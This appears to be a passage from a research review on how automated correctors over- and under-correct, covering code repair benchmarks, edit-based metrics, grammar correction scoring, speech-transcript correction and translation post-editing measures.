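Reitich measured how often a model breaks programs that already work, and whether material from a second model changes that. Llama 3.2 wrote one program for each of 960 short Python tasks, and 357 of the programs passed their tests. Llama then revised each passing program twice, once given only the task and its own program, and once also given material written by Mistral. The instruction and the tests were the same both times.

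Llama broke 28 programs without Mistral's material (7.8 percent) and 100 with it (28.0 percent). The difference is 20.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval of 15.4 to 24.9. Eighty-three programs failed only with the material, and 11 failed only without it. McNemar's test gives z = (83 − 11)/√94 = 7.4, so the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance.

The experiment measured only breaks, because every program in it worked at the start. Mistral's material might have helped with the 603 programs that failed. To make up for the 72 additional breaks, it would have had to fix at least 72 more of those 603, raising the fix rate by about 12 percentage points. A company that could run tests before asking for a revision could avoid this trade-off by sending back only the failing programs.

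### How far a repair exceeds the smallest one

Tests can't detect an overcorrection that leaves the program working. To measure such overcorrections, Zhu and colleagues planted bugs in 400 Python functions averaging 10 lines. Some bugs replace `<` with `<=`, and others shift a list index by one. The fix changes a single token in half of the tasks and never affects more than two lines.

Their main measure compares the model's repair with this reversal:

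excess edit distance = d(model's version, faulty program) − d(minimal repair, faulty program)

Here d is the number of tokens inserted, deleted or replaced, divided by the length of the longer version. Suppose the faulty function has 100 tokens and the minimal repair replaces one, for a distance of 0.01. If a model replaces 20 tokens and adds 25, its version has 125 tokens and its distance is 45/125, or 0.36, so the excess is 0.35. The second measure is added cognitive complexity, a score that rises with branches, loops and nesting. It detects short edits that make a function harder to follow. Both measures cover only repairs that pass the tests, since a model that changed nothing would otherwise look ideal.

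In one task, the minimal repair changed one line. GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, adding input checks, type conversion and other processing that no test required. Among models that solved this task on all five attempts, the median number of inserted lines ranged from 2 to 60.

Zhu and colleagues asked each model to fix the function, then repeated the request with "but keep as much of the original code as possible" added. The table gives results for five models with reasoning turned on. The first number in each cell is for the plain request and the second is for the longer one.

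| | Repairs that pass (%) | Excess edit distance | Added complexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 91.2 → 93.0 | 0.07 → 0.06 | 0.11 → 0.11 |
| Grok 4.3 | 86.3 → 87.8 | 0.10 → 0.05 | 0.09 → 0.03 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85.8 → 87.7 | 0.14 → 0.08 | 0.50 → 0.34 |
| GPT-5.5 | 82.3 → 83.3 | 0.30 → 0.16 | 1.02 → 0.75 |
| GPT-5.4 | 72.3 → 81.0 | 0.39 → 0.23 | 2.31 → 1.35 |

GPT-5.5's excess was about four times that of Claude Opus 4.7 under the plain request. Across all 50 model settings, the extra instruction lowered the average excess from 0.195 to 0.131 and reduced added complexity by 26.6 percent. The share of repairs that passed the tests rose by 2.3 percentage points, so the smaller edits didn't reduce correctness. Much of the over-editing therefore seems to be a default that users can change, though GPT-5.5 still edited far more than Claude after the instruction.

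Edit distance tracks how easy developers find a repair to review. Three experienced developers compared 100 pairs of working repairs without knowing which model wrote them. In 94.8 percent of the pairs where a majority agreed, they found the repair with the lower excess edit distance easier to review.

### Edit precision and edit recall for code

Excess edit distance gives the size of a repair but doesn't show which bugs it fixed. Edit precision and edit recall do, and they give partial credit to a repair that fails its tests. Take a function for a car park that charges 3 dollars for each hour or part of an hour, gives members 20 percent off, and never charges more than 20 dollars:

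```
def parking_fee(minutes, member):
    hours = minutes // 60
    fee = 3 * hours
    if member:
        fee = fee * 0.2
    return max(fee, 20)
```

It has three bugs. It rounds hours down instead of up, it takes 80 percent off for members, and it treats 20 dollars as the minimum fee. Changing one line would fix each bug. Suppose a model returns this:

```
def parking_fee(minutes, member):
    if minutes < 0:
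        raise ValueError("negative time")
    hours = minutes // 60
    if minutes % 60:
        hours = hours + 1
    fee = 3 * hours
    if member:
        fee = fee * 0.8
    return fee
```

The model added four lines and changed two. The fee now has no upper limit, so the program still fails its tests. Zhan and colleagues, who developed a training method called PreciseCoder, check such a repair one bug at a time, with a procedure based on the one in *Precise Debugging Benchmark*:

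1. Software matches each group of edited lines to the nearest bug. Here the four added lines go with the rounding bug.
2. It tests each group together with the reference repair for the other bugs. The rounding and discount edits pass. The edit to the last line fails, because the limit is missing.
3. For each edit that passes, it looks for the smallest set of lines that still fixes the bug. It can drop the check for negative time but needs both lines that round up.

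The model fixed two of three bugs, so recall is 67 percent. Three of its six edited lines were needed, two for the rounding and one for the discount, so precision is 50 percent. The reference repair changes only one line to round up, but the measure allows a few extra lines per bug so that a slightly longer solution doesn't lower precision. Without that allowance, only one of the two rounding lines would count, and precision would be 33 percent.

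As a formula, with ℓ edited lines in total,

precision = (sum over fixed bugs of the smaller of "lines needed" and "reference lines + tolerance") / ℓ

For code, recall is measured in bugs and precision in lines, whereas in the simpler definition both are measured in edits. A long unneeded rewrite therefore lowers precision much more than a short one.

A repair that restructures the whole function can pass every test but fail the matching step, because none of its pieces works when inserted into the reference repair. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* reports results that suggest this happens. A program that passes has normally had all its bugs fixed, so average recall should be at least as high as the pass rate. GPT-5.1-Codex passed 76.1 percent of the single-line tasks, but its recall was only 71.7 percent and its precision 39.7 percent. Claude Sonnet 4.5 passed 75.7 percent, with a recall of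 81.4 percent and a precision of 71.8 percent.

The gap persists in newer models. On longer bugs, including some in real repositories, GPT-5.5 passed 84.3 percent of tasks but had a precision of 60.9 percent, and Gemini 3.1 Pro passed 85.1 percent with a precision of 77.8 percent. Letting models try again, with or without error messages, raised pass rates and recall but generally not precision.

### What happens when training rewards only passing tests

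Developers often train coding models by reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many solutions and training makes it more likely to produce ones like those that succeeded. If success means only passing the tests, a one-line repair and a complete rewrite that both pass get the same reward.

Ke, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *QiMeng-PRepair*, tracked how this affects repairs in Python and in Verilog, a language for designing computer chips. As training went on, the models solved more tasks but changed more of each program. Eventually the number of changed lines exceeded 60 percent of the original program's length. The researchers then added a penalty for large edits, which applied only when enough of the model's attempts at a task succeeded. The table gives percentages for the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder. A "small repair" passes the tests and changes no more lines than the reference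 repair.

| | Python, passes | Python, small repair | Verilog, passes | Verilog, small repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 86.3 | 60.7 | 57.4 | 36.7 |
| Reward for passing only | 89.8 | 47.4 | 68.4 | 8.5 |
| Reward with edit penalty | 91.2 | 81.6 | 68.7 | 68.1 |

On Verilog, training on correctness alone raised the pass rate by 11 points but almost eliminated small repairs. Adding the penalty kept the higher pass rate and made nearly all successful repairs small.

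Zhan and colleagues argue that the number of edited lines is a poor reward because it correlates only weakly (about 0.13) with whether a repair works. Their reward combines the test result with the verified precision and recall described above. When they trained a 9-billion-parameter model with Ke and colleagues' penalty, it passed 59.3 percent of tasks, compared with 63.9 percent when trained on tests alone and 62.5 percent with PreciseCoder. At 27 billion parameters, however, the penalty did not lower the pass rate, so the evidence against it is mixed.

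They also asked each model to fix 1,512 programs that had no bug. "Left alone" is the share of these that the model returned unchanged, and "broken" is the share that failed their tests afterward. Both are percentages, like the pass rate and precision on programs with bugs.

| | Passes | Precision | Lines edited | Left alone | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, before training | 36.5 | 35.8 | 15.3 | 30.6 | 19.3 |
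| Trained on tests only | 55.1 | 30.0 | 13.8 | 19.3 | 17.8 |
| PreciseCoder | 55.3 | 64.9 | 3.0 | 48.0 | 13.5 |
| Qwen3.6-27B, before training | 72.9 | 49.8 | 7.4 | 31.1 | 15.5 |
| Trained on tests only | 76.3 | 43.2 | 7.9 | 26.9 | 12.6 |
| PreciseCoder | 79.3 | 79.2 | 2.6 | 45.8 | 11.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 86.1 | 61.5 | 4.1 | 48.0 | 9.3 |

Training on tests alone made both Qwen models more likely to edit correct code, although they broke slightly fewer programs. PreciseCoder made them less likely to edit correct code, even though its training data contained no correct programs. Most of its benefit came from this drop in editing. After PreciseCoder training, the 27-billion-parameter model still broke about one in five of the correct programs it edited (11.1/54.2, compared with 15.5/68.9 before training).

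Even GPT-5.6 Sol changed just over half of the correct programs. It fixed 86.1 percent of the buggy programs and broke 9.3 percent of the correct ones. With a fix rate f and a break rate b, asking a model to fix every program in a collection would do net harm if the share that already worked were above f/(f + b). That limit is about 90 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and 78 percent for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, which fixed 76.1 percent and broke 21.5 percent. These limits apply to short programs with planted bugs and would differ for other code.

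Models change correct code partly because the request to "fix this" implies that something is wrong. Zhan and colleagues told the models to check for a bug first and to return the code unchanged if there was none. The 27-billion-parameter model without PreciseCoder's training then left 75.5 percent of correct programs unchanged, up from 31.1 percent, which was a larger improvement than the training had produced. With both the training and the new instruction, the model left 80.4 percent unchanged and broke 5.8 percent. An instruction like this could also lead a model to overlook real bugs, so anyone adopting it should remeasure the fix rate too.

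The benefits also carried over to larger projects. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real issues from Python projects, the 27-billion-parameter PreciseCoder model resolved 70.8 percent, compared with 69.5 percent after training on tests alone. When the researchers applied the correct fix before the agent started work, PreciseCoder broke 8.9 percent of the projects, compared with 13.1 percent for the model trained on tests alone.

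### Wrong patches that pass the tests

All these figures depend on the quality of the tests. A weak test suite counts some wrong repairs as fixes and misses some breaks.

*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (2025) explains that SWE-bench runs only the test files that the project's developers changed when they fixed the issue. A patch can therefore break a feature whose tests are in another file and still count as correct. The study ran all the developers' tests on 877 patches that had passed, and 68 patches (7.8 percent) failed.

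Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, wrote stronger tests for SWE-bench Verified. They had a language model write tests for the code around each fix, then produce deliberately wrong patches that still passed the tests, along with new tests to reject them. Of 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests, from the 30 highest-ranked agents at the end of 2025, 2,184 (19.8 percent) failed the stronger ones. The top agent's score fell from 78.8 to 62.2 percent, which moved it to fifth place.

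In one issue, Django, a web framework, had to pass a database password to another program that accepts it only as text. The original test used a text password, so 25 patches passed even though they didn't convert other values, such as numbers, to text. They failed the new test, which used a password that wasn't text. In a sample of 100 rejected patches, the researchers classed 47 as logic errors and 35 as incomplete fixes. Many of the patches first counted as successes were therefore undercorrections.

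Stronger tests can also reject good patches. Yu and colleagues found that their new tests for 53 of the 500 issues required details specific to the developers' solution, such as behaviour the issue didn't specify. They revised or removed those tests before calculating the results above. With all 53 issues excluded, the new tests still rejected 1,683 patches, or 15 percent of the original total, so the overall finding doesn't depend on the revised tests.

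It is often hard to tell whether a patch is wrong. *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (Wu, Feng and colleagues, 2026) reviews how studies decide this. In the study of 877 patches, software also compared each patch's behaviour with that of the developers' fix and flagged 260 for differences. People examined 77 of the flagged patches and judged 22 wrong and 4 right, but couldn't decide about the other 51. Counting every flagged patch as wrong would have reported far more errors than the study could establish.

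Tests become less informative once the corrector has used them. Wu and colleagues describe an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet revised its patches using tests generated by another program. The number of patches passing those tests rose by 22, from 229 to 251, but the number that also passed a hidden set of tests rose by only 8, from 179 to 187. A fair score therefore needs some tests whose contents and results the corrector has never seen.

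### When a larger rewrite may be better

A programmer might object that the smallest repair is often not the best one. The code around a bug may be badly designed, and an added input check may prevent a future failure. On this view, edit precision penalises models for being thorough.

The planted-bug studies offer some evidence against this. For Zhu and colleagues, an annotator examined 100 working repairs with high excess edit distance, without being shown which model wrote them. The annotator found unneeded edits in 79, judged 17 to be valid alternative fixes and was unsure about 4. So the measure misjudged some, but not most, of these repairs. Similarly, only 1.9 percent of the low-precision repairs examined for *Precise Debugging Benchmark* fixed a genuine bug that the reference solution missed.

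Some of the extra edits also changed what the program did. Zhu and colleagues used GPT-5.5 to classify 530 heavily over-edited repairs, and 34.7 percent of them altered outputs or side effects. In one, GPT-5.5 repaired a function that wrote one record per line to a file, but the repaired version wrote a single list. The tests passed, though any other program that read the file line by line would have stopped working.

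But planting small bugs in correct functions almost guarantees that a small repair is best, while real bugs can come from a design that needs changing. Real fixes also vary more. Wu and colleagues cite a study in which 45 of 177 correct patches differed from the developers' own, and some of those 45 changed a different part of the code. A patch larger than the developers' fix may therefore be a reasonable alternative.

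Preferring small edits is also risky when the tests are weak. In the Django example, leaving out the conversion to text made the patch shorter and the original test still passed, so rewarding the smallest passing edit would have favoured the wrong patch. It makes sense to strengthen the tests before penalising extra lines, and to treat edit size as a reason to look more closely at a patch, not as proof that it is worse.

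If the surrounding code also needs work, a team can ask for the fix and the rewrite as separate changes. A reviewer can then check a short fix against the tests for the bug, and the fix doesn't have to wait while they consider whether the rewrite is worth having.

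## Text with identifiable errors: grammar and transcription

A sentence has no tests to run, so researchers usually compare a grammar correction with an annotator's version, the reference.

### From sentence to score

Scoring takes four steps:

1. Software aligns the original sentence with the corrected one, word by word.
2. It extracts the corrector's edits, which are the places where the two differ.
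3. It extracts the annotator's edits in the same way, from the original and the reference.
4. It compares the two lists. An edit on both is a hit, an edit only on the corrector's list counts as unneeded, and an edit only on the annotator's list is a miss.

Suppose a student writes "My sister work in a shops near the old station and like her job." The annotator makes three edits, changing "work" to "works", "shops" to "shop" and "like" to "likes". Two correctors return these versions:

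- **Overcorrecting:** "My sister works in a shop near the historic station and likes her work."
- **Undercorrecting:** "My sister works in a shops near the old station and like her job."

The counts give edit precision and edit recall, and a third formula combines them:

precision = hits / (hits + unneeded edits)

recall = hits / (hits + misses)

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall / (0.25 × precision + recall)

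| | Hits | Unneeded | Misses | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overcorrecting | 3 | 2 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.65 |
| Undercorrecting | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1.00 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

The undercorrecting version scores higher, although it leaves two of the three errors in place. F1, a similar score that weights precision and recall equally, would give the overcorrecting version 0.75 and the undercorrecting version 0.50.

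F0.5 gives precision twice the weight of recall. According to the survey *Grammatical Error Correction* (Bryant, Yuan and colleagues, 2022), researchers generally think it more important for a system to be right when it makes a change than to catch every error. Cotet, Ruseti and Dascalu, in *Neural Grammatical Error Correction for Romanian*, also hold that a system should suggest a correction only when it is quite sure. A wrong correction may lead a learner who trusts the software to "unlearn" something that was right, whereas a missed error leaves them no worse off.

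The boundaries of an edit are partly arbitrary. Changing "has eating" to "was eaten" can count as one edit or two, and if the corrector's and annotator's lists divide it differently, a simple comparison finds no match. One common program, the M2 scorer, tries different groupings and keeps the one with the most matches. Another, ERRANT, divides edits by fixed linguistic rules and sorts them by type of error.

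### When a valid correction doesn't match

A corrector could also fix the student's "a shops" by deleting "a", giving "My sister works in shops near the old station and likes her job". This is good English, but the software would count the deletion as unneeded and the unchanged "shops" as a miss, for an F0.5 of 0.67. If the corrector had fixed the two verbs and left "a shops" alone, the score would have been higher, at 0.91.

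Choshen and Abend (2018), in *Inherent Biases in Reference-based Evaluation for Grammatical Error Correction and Text Simplification*, argue that this pushes developers towards systems that undercorrect. Suppose a system suspects that a phrase is wrong. If it leaves the phrase alone, it matches the reference only when the suspicion was mistaken. If it changes the phrase, it needs both a valid correction and a reference that contains that correction. Leaving the phrase alone therefore pays when

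chance of a valid correction × chance that the references include it < 1 − chance that the phrase is wrong

For example, a system may be 80 percent sure that a phrase is wrong and have a 70 percent chance of correcting it validly. If the references cover a quarter of the valid corrections, changing the phrase matches a reference 17.5 percent of the time, and leaving it alone matches 20 percent of the time. Because F0.5 gives extra weight to precision, leaving the phrase alone scores better even more often.

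The incentive should be strongest for errors with many possible repairs, such as a badly chosen word, and weakest for errors with only one or two, such as a missing plural ending. Choshen and Abend found roughly this pattern in systems from a 2014 competition. On average, the systems made fewer edits than the annotators for every type of error, and the shortfall was generally largest for word choice.

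To find out how much the references leave out, Choshen and Abend had crowdworkers correct 52 short sentences many times, and estimated that each sentence had 1,351 different corrections on average. That figure is probably too high, since other workers rejected about a fifth of the rarest corrections, but the valid corrections still far outnumber any usual set of references. They then simulated a perfect corrector, which always gives a valid correction of the kind people give. With two references per sentence, its F0.5 was only 0.42, lower than two real systems had scored.

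### More references and other judges

Collecting more references helps, but each one adds less than the last. With 20 references per sentence, the perfect corrector's sentence matched one of them only about half the time. More references did reduce the incentive to undercorrect. When Choshen and Abend picked the highest-scoring of one system's 100 candidate corrections for each sentence, the chosen corrections changed more words as the number of references grew.

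A cheaper method is to have a model judge the edits that match no reference. *JELV* (Zhan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) places each such edit in an otherwise correct sentence and checks whether the result is grammatical, keeps the meaning and reads more fluently. Edits that pass count as hits. The judge, a chain of three language models, agreed with human experts on about 91 percent of edits, and a smaller model that is cheap enough for routine scoring was right on 79 percent. Because the test rewards fluency, it can also count a stylistic change to a sound phrase as a hit, so it is better suited to tasks where polishing is welcome than to tasks where only errors should change.

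In *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of LLMs for Grammatical Error Correction*, Labib, Wang and colleagues (2026) measured how often a correction that differs from the reference is still valid. They took 1,730 such corrections by a version of GPT-4o trained for the task. Two other language models compared each with the reference, and people decided the cases where the models disagreed. GPT-4o's correction was judged better in 35.6 percent of cases, the reference in 26.2 percent, and the two equally valid in 38.2 percent. So about 74 percent of the apparent failures were judged at least as good as the reference.

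The published percentages imply that people found GPT-4o's version at least as good in 82 percent of the cases they decided, compared with 69 percent of the cases where the two language models agreed. This is some evidence against the language models favouring another model's style, although the people saw only the disputed cases, which may have been closer calls.

*Don't Count the Edits, Judge by the Outcome Alone* (2026) goes further and proposes training a model to score corrections without a reference, using only the original sentence and the correction. The score has to reflect whether the correction resolves the original's errors, since a fluent sentence may have little to do with what the writer meant.

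Researchers have also asked people to rank the outputs directly. Napoles, Sakaguchi and colleagues did this first, in *Ground Truth for Grammatical Error Correction Metrics* (2015). They found that the M2 scorer's ranking of systems didn't correlate well with the human ranking. But human rankings also have problems. Bryant and colleagues report that a second group ran nearly the same experiment and got very different correlations. In a later study, people's ratings of single sentences correlated at only 0.3 to 0.6, though their ratings of whole systems agreed closely. Choshen and Abend point out that if every system in a ranking undercorrects, researchers can't use the ranking to tell whether a score rewards undercorrection.

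### Comparing the correction with the original

F0.5 has no do-nothing baseline. A text left alone scores 0, and so does a text with ten wrong changes and no right ones. Felice and Briscoe (2015), in *Towards a standard evaluation method for grammatical error detection and correction*, propose an improvement measure that compares the corrected text with the original. It counts words instead of edits, with punctuation marks as words, and gives double weight to the words that the corrector changed:

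weighted accuracy = (2 × hits + sound words left alone) / (2 × hits + 2 × unneeded + sound words left alone + misses)

If the corrector replaces a faulty word with another wrong one, the word counts as half an unneeded edit and half a miss. The improvement is then the share of the possible gain that the corrector achieved:

improvement = (new accuracy − old accuracy) / (1 − old accuracy)

If accuracy falls, the formula is new accuracy / old accuracy − 1, so the result always lies between −1 and 1.

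The student's sentence has 15 words, counting the full stop, and 12 are correct, so its accuracy before correction is 12/15, or 0.80. The overcorrecting version scores (6 + 10)/(6 + 4 + 10), also 0.80, and the undercorrecting version scores (2 + 12)/(2 + 12 + 2), or 0.875.

| | F0.5 | Weighted accuracy | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 0 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Overcorrecting | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0 |
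| Undercorrecting | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.38 |
| Valid, but "in shops" | 0.67 | 0.83 | 0.17 |

The overcorrecting version scores nearly as high as the undercorrecting one on F0.5. On the improvement measure, its two unneeded edits cancel out all three repairs. The improvement measure also depends on the reference, as the last row shows, where a faultless correction scores less than the 1 it should.

Rearranging the formula gives the precision that a corrector needs to improve a text, provided that every edit either matches the reference or changes a sound word:

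precision needed = (1 + share of words that are sound) / 3

The threshold is 60 percent for the student's sentence, the same as the precision of the overcorrecting version, and 65 percent for a text in which 95 percent of the words are correct. Recall doesn't affect the threshold.

Felice and Briscoe applied the measure to 12 systems from the 2014 competition, on sentences in which about 95 percent of the words were already correct. Only one system improved the text. It made 19 correct changes and 7 incorrect ones, a precision of 73 percent, and left more than 97 percent of the errors uncorrected. The system with the highest F0.5 had a precision of 46 percent, and by this measure it made the text slightly worse. The measure and F0.5 tended to rank the systems in opposite orders (a correlation of −0.53).

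Whether the second system improved the text depends on how many of its edits were valid but missing from the references. If half of its unmatched changes were valid, its true precision would be about 73 percent and it would have improved the text. Felice and Briscoe reduced this problem by combining corrections from several annotators, so that a system could match one annotator on one error and a different annotator on another.

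According to Bryant and colleagues, early studies found a weak negative correlation between the improvement measure and human rankings, but a 2019 comparison found it to be the best single measure across several kinds of text. In that comparison, its correlations with human judgement ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 on three datasets, while those of F0.5, as ERRANT calculates it, ranged from 0.40 to 0.92.

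### Restraining language models

The systems that Choshen and Abend studied undercorrected, but general-purpose language models tend to overcorrect. They rewrite correct phrases to make them more fluent, even when told only to fix errors. Three recent studies describe methods meant to remove the unneeded edits without losing the needed ones.

In *Edit-level Majority Voting Mitigates Over-Correction in LLM-based Grammatical Error Correction*, Goto, Sakai and Watanabe (2026) have a model correct each sentence eight times and keep only the edits that appear in enough of the versions. There are few ways to fix a missing article, so the same fix tends to recur, while stylistic changes vary between versions.

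In *Encode Errors*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) choose better examples to put in the model's instructions. They use the model's internal activity to find sentences with similar errors, including cases where the model had earlier overcorrected, whereas most methods select sentences about similar subjects.

In *Leveraging What's Overfixed*, Park, Do and Lee (2025) first encourage GPT-3.5 to overcorrect by telling it to "find as many errors as you can". They then pass the original text and GPT-3.5's version to a smaller model trained to undo the bad edits and fix the errors GPT-3.5 missed. Some of the smaller model's training examples keep only the GPT-3.5 edits that match the reference and restore the original text everywhere else.

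The table gives one result from each study, in percent. The texts differ, so only the change within each row is meaningful.

| | Precision | Recall | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting (Llama-3.1-8B, English text with few errors) | 19.8 → 37.9 | 61.5 → 33.1 | 22.9 → 36.9 |
| Similar errors as examples (Llama-3.1-8B, Romanian) | 40.3 → 48.5 | 45.5 → 45.6 | 41.3 → 47.9 |
| Overcorrect, then repair (GPT-3.5 and a smaller model, English essays) | 51.9 → 78.0 | 69.4 → 67.8 | 54.6 → 75.7 |

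Voting nearly doubled Llama's precision but lost almost half of its correct edits. F0.5 still rose by 14 points. The researchers chose the number of votes an edit needed by maximising the score on separate practice data. On text with few errors, this produced the strictest rule, eight votes out of eight, for all three general-purpose models. On a dataset whose references also include rewrites for fluency, they maximised a different score, and the best rule needed only one to three votes. The references and the score therefore heavily influence how cautious the "best" corrector is, much as Choshen and Abend argued.

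Peng and colleagues report a reduction of nearly 30 percent in unneeded edits. That figure is for Romanian, where unneeded edits fell from 1,603 to 1,153 while hits went from 1,080 to 1,081. Compared with the best alternative method in each language, unneeded edits fell by about 15 percent in German and 11 percent in English. Even in Romanian, slightly more than half of the remaining edits matched no reference.

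The two-stage method kept nearly all of GPT-3.5's recall and removed most of its unneeded edits. Its F0.5 of 75.7 on the English essays was 1.3 points above the best competing single model that Park and colleagues list. On CoNLL-14, an older test set, it scored 65.1, below the best competitor's 67.8. The method still shows that an overcorrected draft can be useful if a second corrector can tell which edits to undo.

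### Editing text that has no errors

Precision depends on the text as well as the corrector. Suppose a corrector repairs 70 percent of errors and makes 0.4 unneeded edits per 100 characters on any text. Its precision is 56 percent on text with 0.72 errors per 100 characters, 37 percent on text with 0.33, and zero on text without errors. The number of edits per 100 characters on error-free text measures overcorrection more directly, because every edit there is unneeded. This measure corresponds to the break rate for right-or-wrong answers.

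Kai, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CLFEC*, measured this on Chinese news, financial, legal and medical writing. They planted language errors and factual errors in some paragraphs and left others free of errors. Each model worked in four ways: from a single instruction, in one pass with web search, in two passes (language first, then facts with web search), and as an agent that lists the checks it plans to make before it edits. These are the edits per 100 characters on the error-free paragraphs:

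| | Single instruction | One pass with search | Two passes | Agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.46 | 1.09 | 1.15 | 0.39 |
| GLM-4.7 | 0.33 | 0.43 | 0.52 | 0.15 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.68 | 0.27 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.34 | 0.96 | 0.95 | 0.87 |

The worst paragraphs, which had both kinds of error, needed only 0.72 edits per 100 characters. DeepSeek, working in two passes, edited error-free text at a higher rate than that. The models often gave vague reasons for such edits, like "more formal".

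Kai and colleagues attribute the increase in overcorrection to the second pass. That fits Kimi, whose rate more than doubled. But DeepSeek and Qwen made about as many edits in one pass with search as in two, so for them the search step, or the instructions that came with it, seems a more likely cause.

A low edit rate, like a low break rate, means little by itself. With a single instruction, the small model Qwen3-4B made 0.23 edits per 100 characters but corrected only a fifth of the planted errors.

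Proofreaders of published material work on text that is nearly error-free. Kai and colleagues ran three commercial proofreading products on 2 million characters of professional text, mostly from government websites. On average, each product found about 4 errors per 10,000 characters that people confirmed. The products caught 22 to 40 percent of the errors in the benchmark, so the real number may be two to five times as high. On error-free text, GLM's agent made 15 edits per 10,000 characters, the fewest of the large models, so on published writing it might make about as many unneeded edits as there are errors to find.

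### Correcting speech transcripts

A transcript of someone reading aloud has one right version, the words they read, so valid alternatives are much less of a problem. The usual score is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words in the reference.

*Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (Hao, Amooie and colleagues, 2026) tested corrections of transcripts in West Frisian, a language with about 400,000 speakers in the Netherlands. Speech recognition software produced its five best guesses for each recorded sentence. GPT-5.1 then either chose one of the guesses or wrote its own version, without access to the recording. The table gives word error rates for a public collection of recordings.

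| | Word error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Software's first guess | 13.5 |
| GPT-5.1 choosing among the five | 12.1 |
| Best possible choice among the five | 9.6 |
| GPT-5.1 writing freely | 8.9 |

Writing the correction freely did better than always choosing the best of the five guesses would have, because the right words were often in none of them. For one sentence, all five guesses lacked the Frisian words for "there" and "only", and GPT-5.1 restored both.

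Hao and colleagues also sorted the sentences by whether their word error rate improved, got worse or stayed the same. When GPT-5.1 chose among the guesses, 13.6 percent of sentences improved, 83.7 percent stayed the same and 2.7 percent got worse. When it wrote freely, 35.1 percent improved, but a larger share also got worse. A sentence's rate can stay the same when the model corrects one word and spoils another, so the researchers also counted individual errors. Writing freely, GPT-5.1 removed 1,751 of 3,866 errors and introduced 422 new ones. This net reduction of 34 percent accounts for the fall in word error rate from 13.5 to 8.9.

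GPT-5.1 might have seen the public sentences during training, so the researchers recorded four people reading 203 sentences that were not available online. The word error rate fell from 21.1 to 13.8 percent, with 54.9 percent of transcripts improving and 7.5 percent getting worse, so memory of the test sentences doesn't explain the gains.

Results from Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, show why the unchanged sentences need their own category. After training on Frisian transcripts, the model left 97.3 percent of the public sentences unchanged when writing freely, and the word error rate fell only from 13.5 to 13.4 percent.

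Restricting a corrector to the speech recognizer's guesses limits how much it can improve a transcript, but it also limits the kind of harm it can do, because every word in the chosen transcript came from software that processed the recording. A model that writes freely without the audio can replace an odd but accurate phrase with a more likely one, and a reader would have no reason to suspect the change.

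## Text with no single right version: translation and prose

Two good translations of a paragraph may share few words, and two good editors may change different sentences, so comparing a correction with a single reference is a poor way to judge it, as is often the case for grammar. For translation, researchers often use scores from a model trained on people's ratings. For prose, they usually ask people which version they prefer. Both methods can credit a good change that no reference contains, but they also introduce errors of their own.

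### Scoring a revised translation

Translators call the correction of a machine translation post-editing, and when a model does the work it is automatic post-editing. One common way to score the result uses COMET, a neural network trained on people's ratings of translations. WMT (2025), the Conference on Machine Translation, defines the gain from a correction as

ΔCOMET = COMET(source, corrected translation) − COMET(source, draft)

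The do-nothing baseline is built in, since leaving the draft alone gives a ΔCOMET of 0. WMT also divides the gain by the amount of editing, to discourage needless rewriting:

gain-to-edit ratio = ΔCOMET / edit rate

The edit rate is the number of words inserted, deleted, replaced or moved, divided by the length of the draft. Suppose a 20-word draft scores 0.78 and four correctors revise it:

| | Words edited | Edit rate | New score | ΔCOMET | Ratio |
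|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A repairs one fault of several | 1 | 0.05 | 0.79 | +0.01 | 0.20 |
| B repairs all the faults | 8 | 0.40 | 0.84 | +0.06 | 0.15 |
| C spoils one word | 1 | 0.05 | 0.77 | −0.01 | −0.20 |
| D rewrites the sentence badly | 12 | 0.60 | 0.72 | −0.06 | −0.10 |

Among helpful revisions, the ratio is biased towards undercorrection: B gained six times as much as A but has the lower ratio. The bias reverses among harmful revisions. D did six times as much damage as C, but its ratio is closer to zero because the damage is spread over more edits.

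Dividing by a small edit rate also magnifies noise. If a corrector changes one word in a 40-word draft and the score rises by 0.003 by chance, the ratio is 0.12, almost as good as B's. With no edits, the ratio is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. Reporting the gain and the edit rate separately is safer.

### The WMT25 correction task

*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) reports a competition in automatic post-editing. The competition used 6,000 segments, 1,000 each from English into Chinese, Czech, Icelandic, Japanese, Russian and Ukrainian. Entrants received the source, a machine translation, a quality score and a list of suspected errors, and had to improve the translation with as few changes as possible.

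Three teams entered six systems. The organisers added two baselines that used the open model Gemma 3 27B. One was a redo baseline, which translated the source again without using the draft, and the other edited the draft using automatically detected errors. The table gives average changes from the draft. BLEURT and chrF both compare a translation with a professional translator's version. BLEURT measures similarity in meaning, while chrF measures overlap in strings of characters on a scale of 0 to 100.

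| System | Method | ΔCOMET | Gain-to-edit ratio | ΔBLEURT | ΔchrF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SurreyPAI 1 | Retranslate, keep the version with the best score | +0.020 | 0.016 | +0.010 | −0.6 |
| Phrase 1 | Improve fluency, reasoning in steps | +0.003 | 0.006 | −0.011 | +1.1 |
| Editing baseline | Edit the detected errors | 0.000 | −0.001 | −0.004 | −0.3 |
| Redo baseline | Retranslate once | 0.000 | 0.000 | +0.003 | +3.7 |
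| Pacifico | Explain the errors, then correct them | −0.006 | −0.033 | −0.024 | −1.4 |
| Phrase 3 | Correct errors only | −0.006 | −0.025 | −0.118 | +1.2 |
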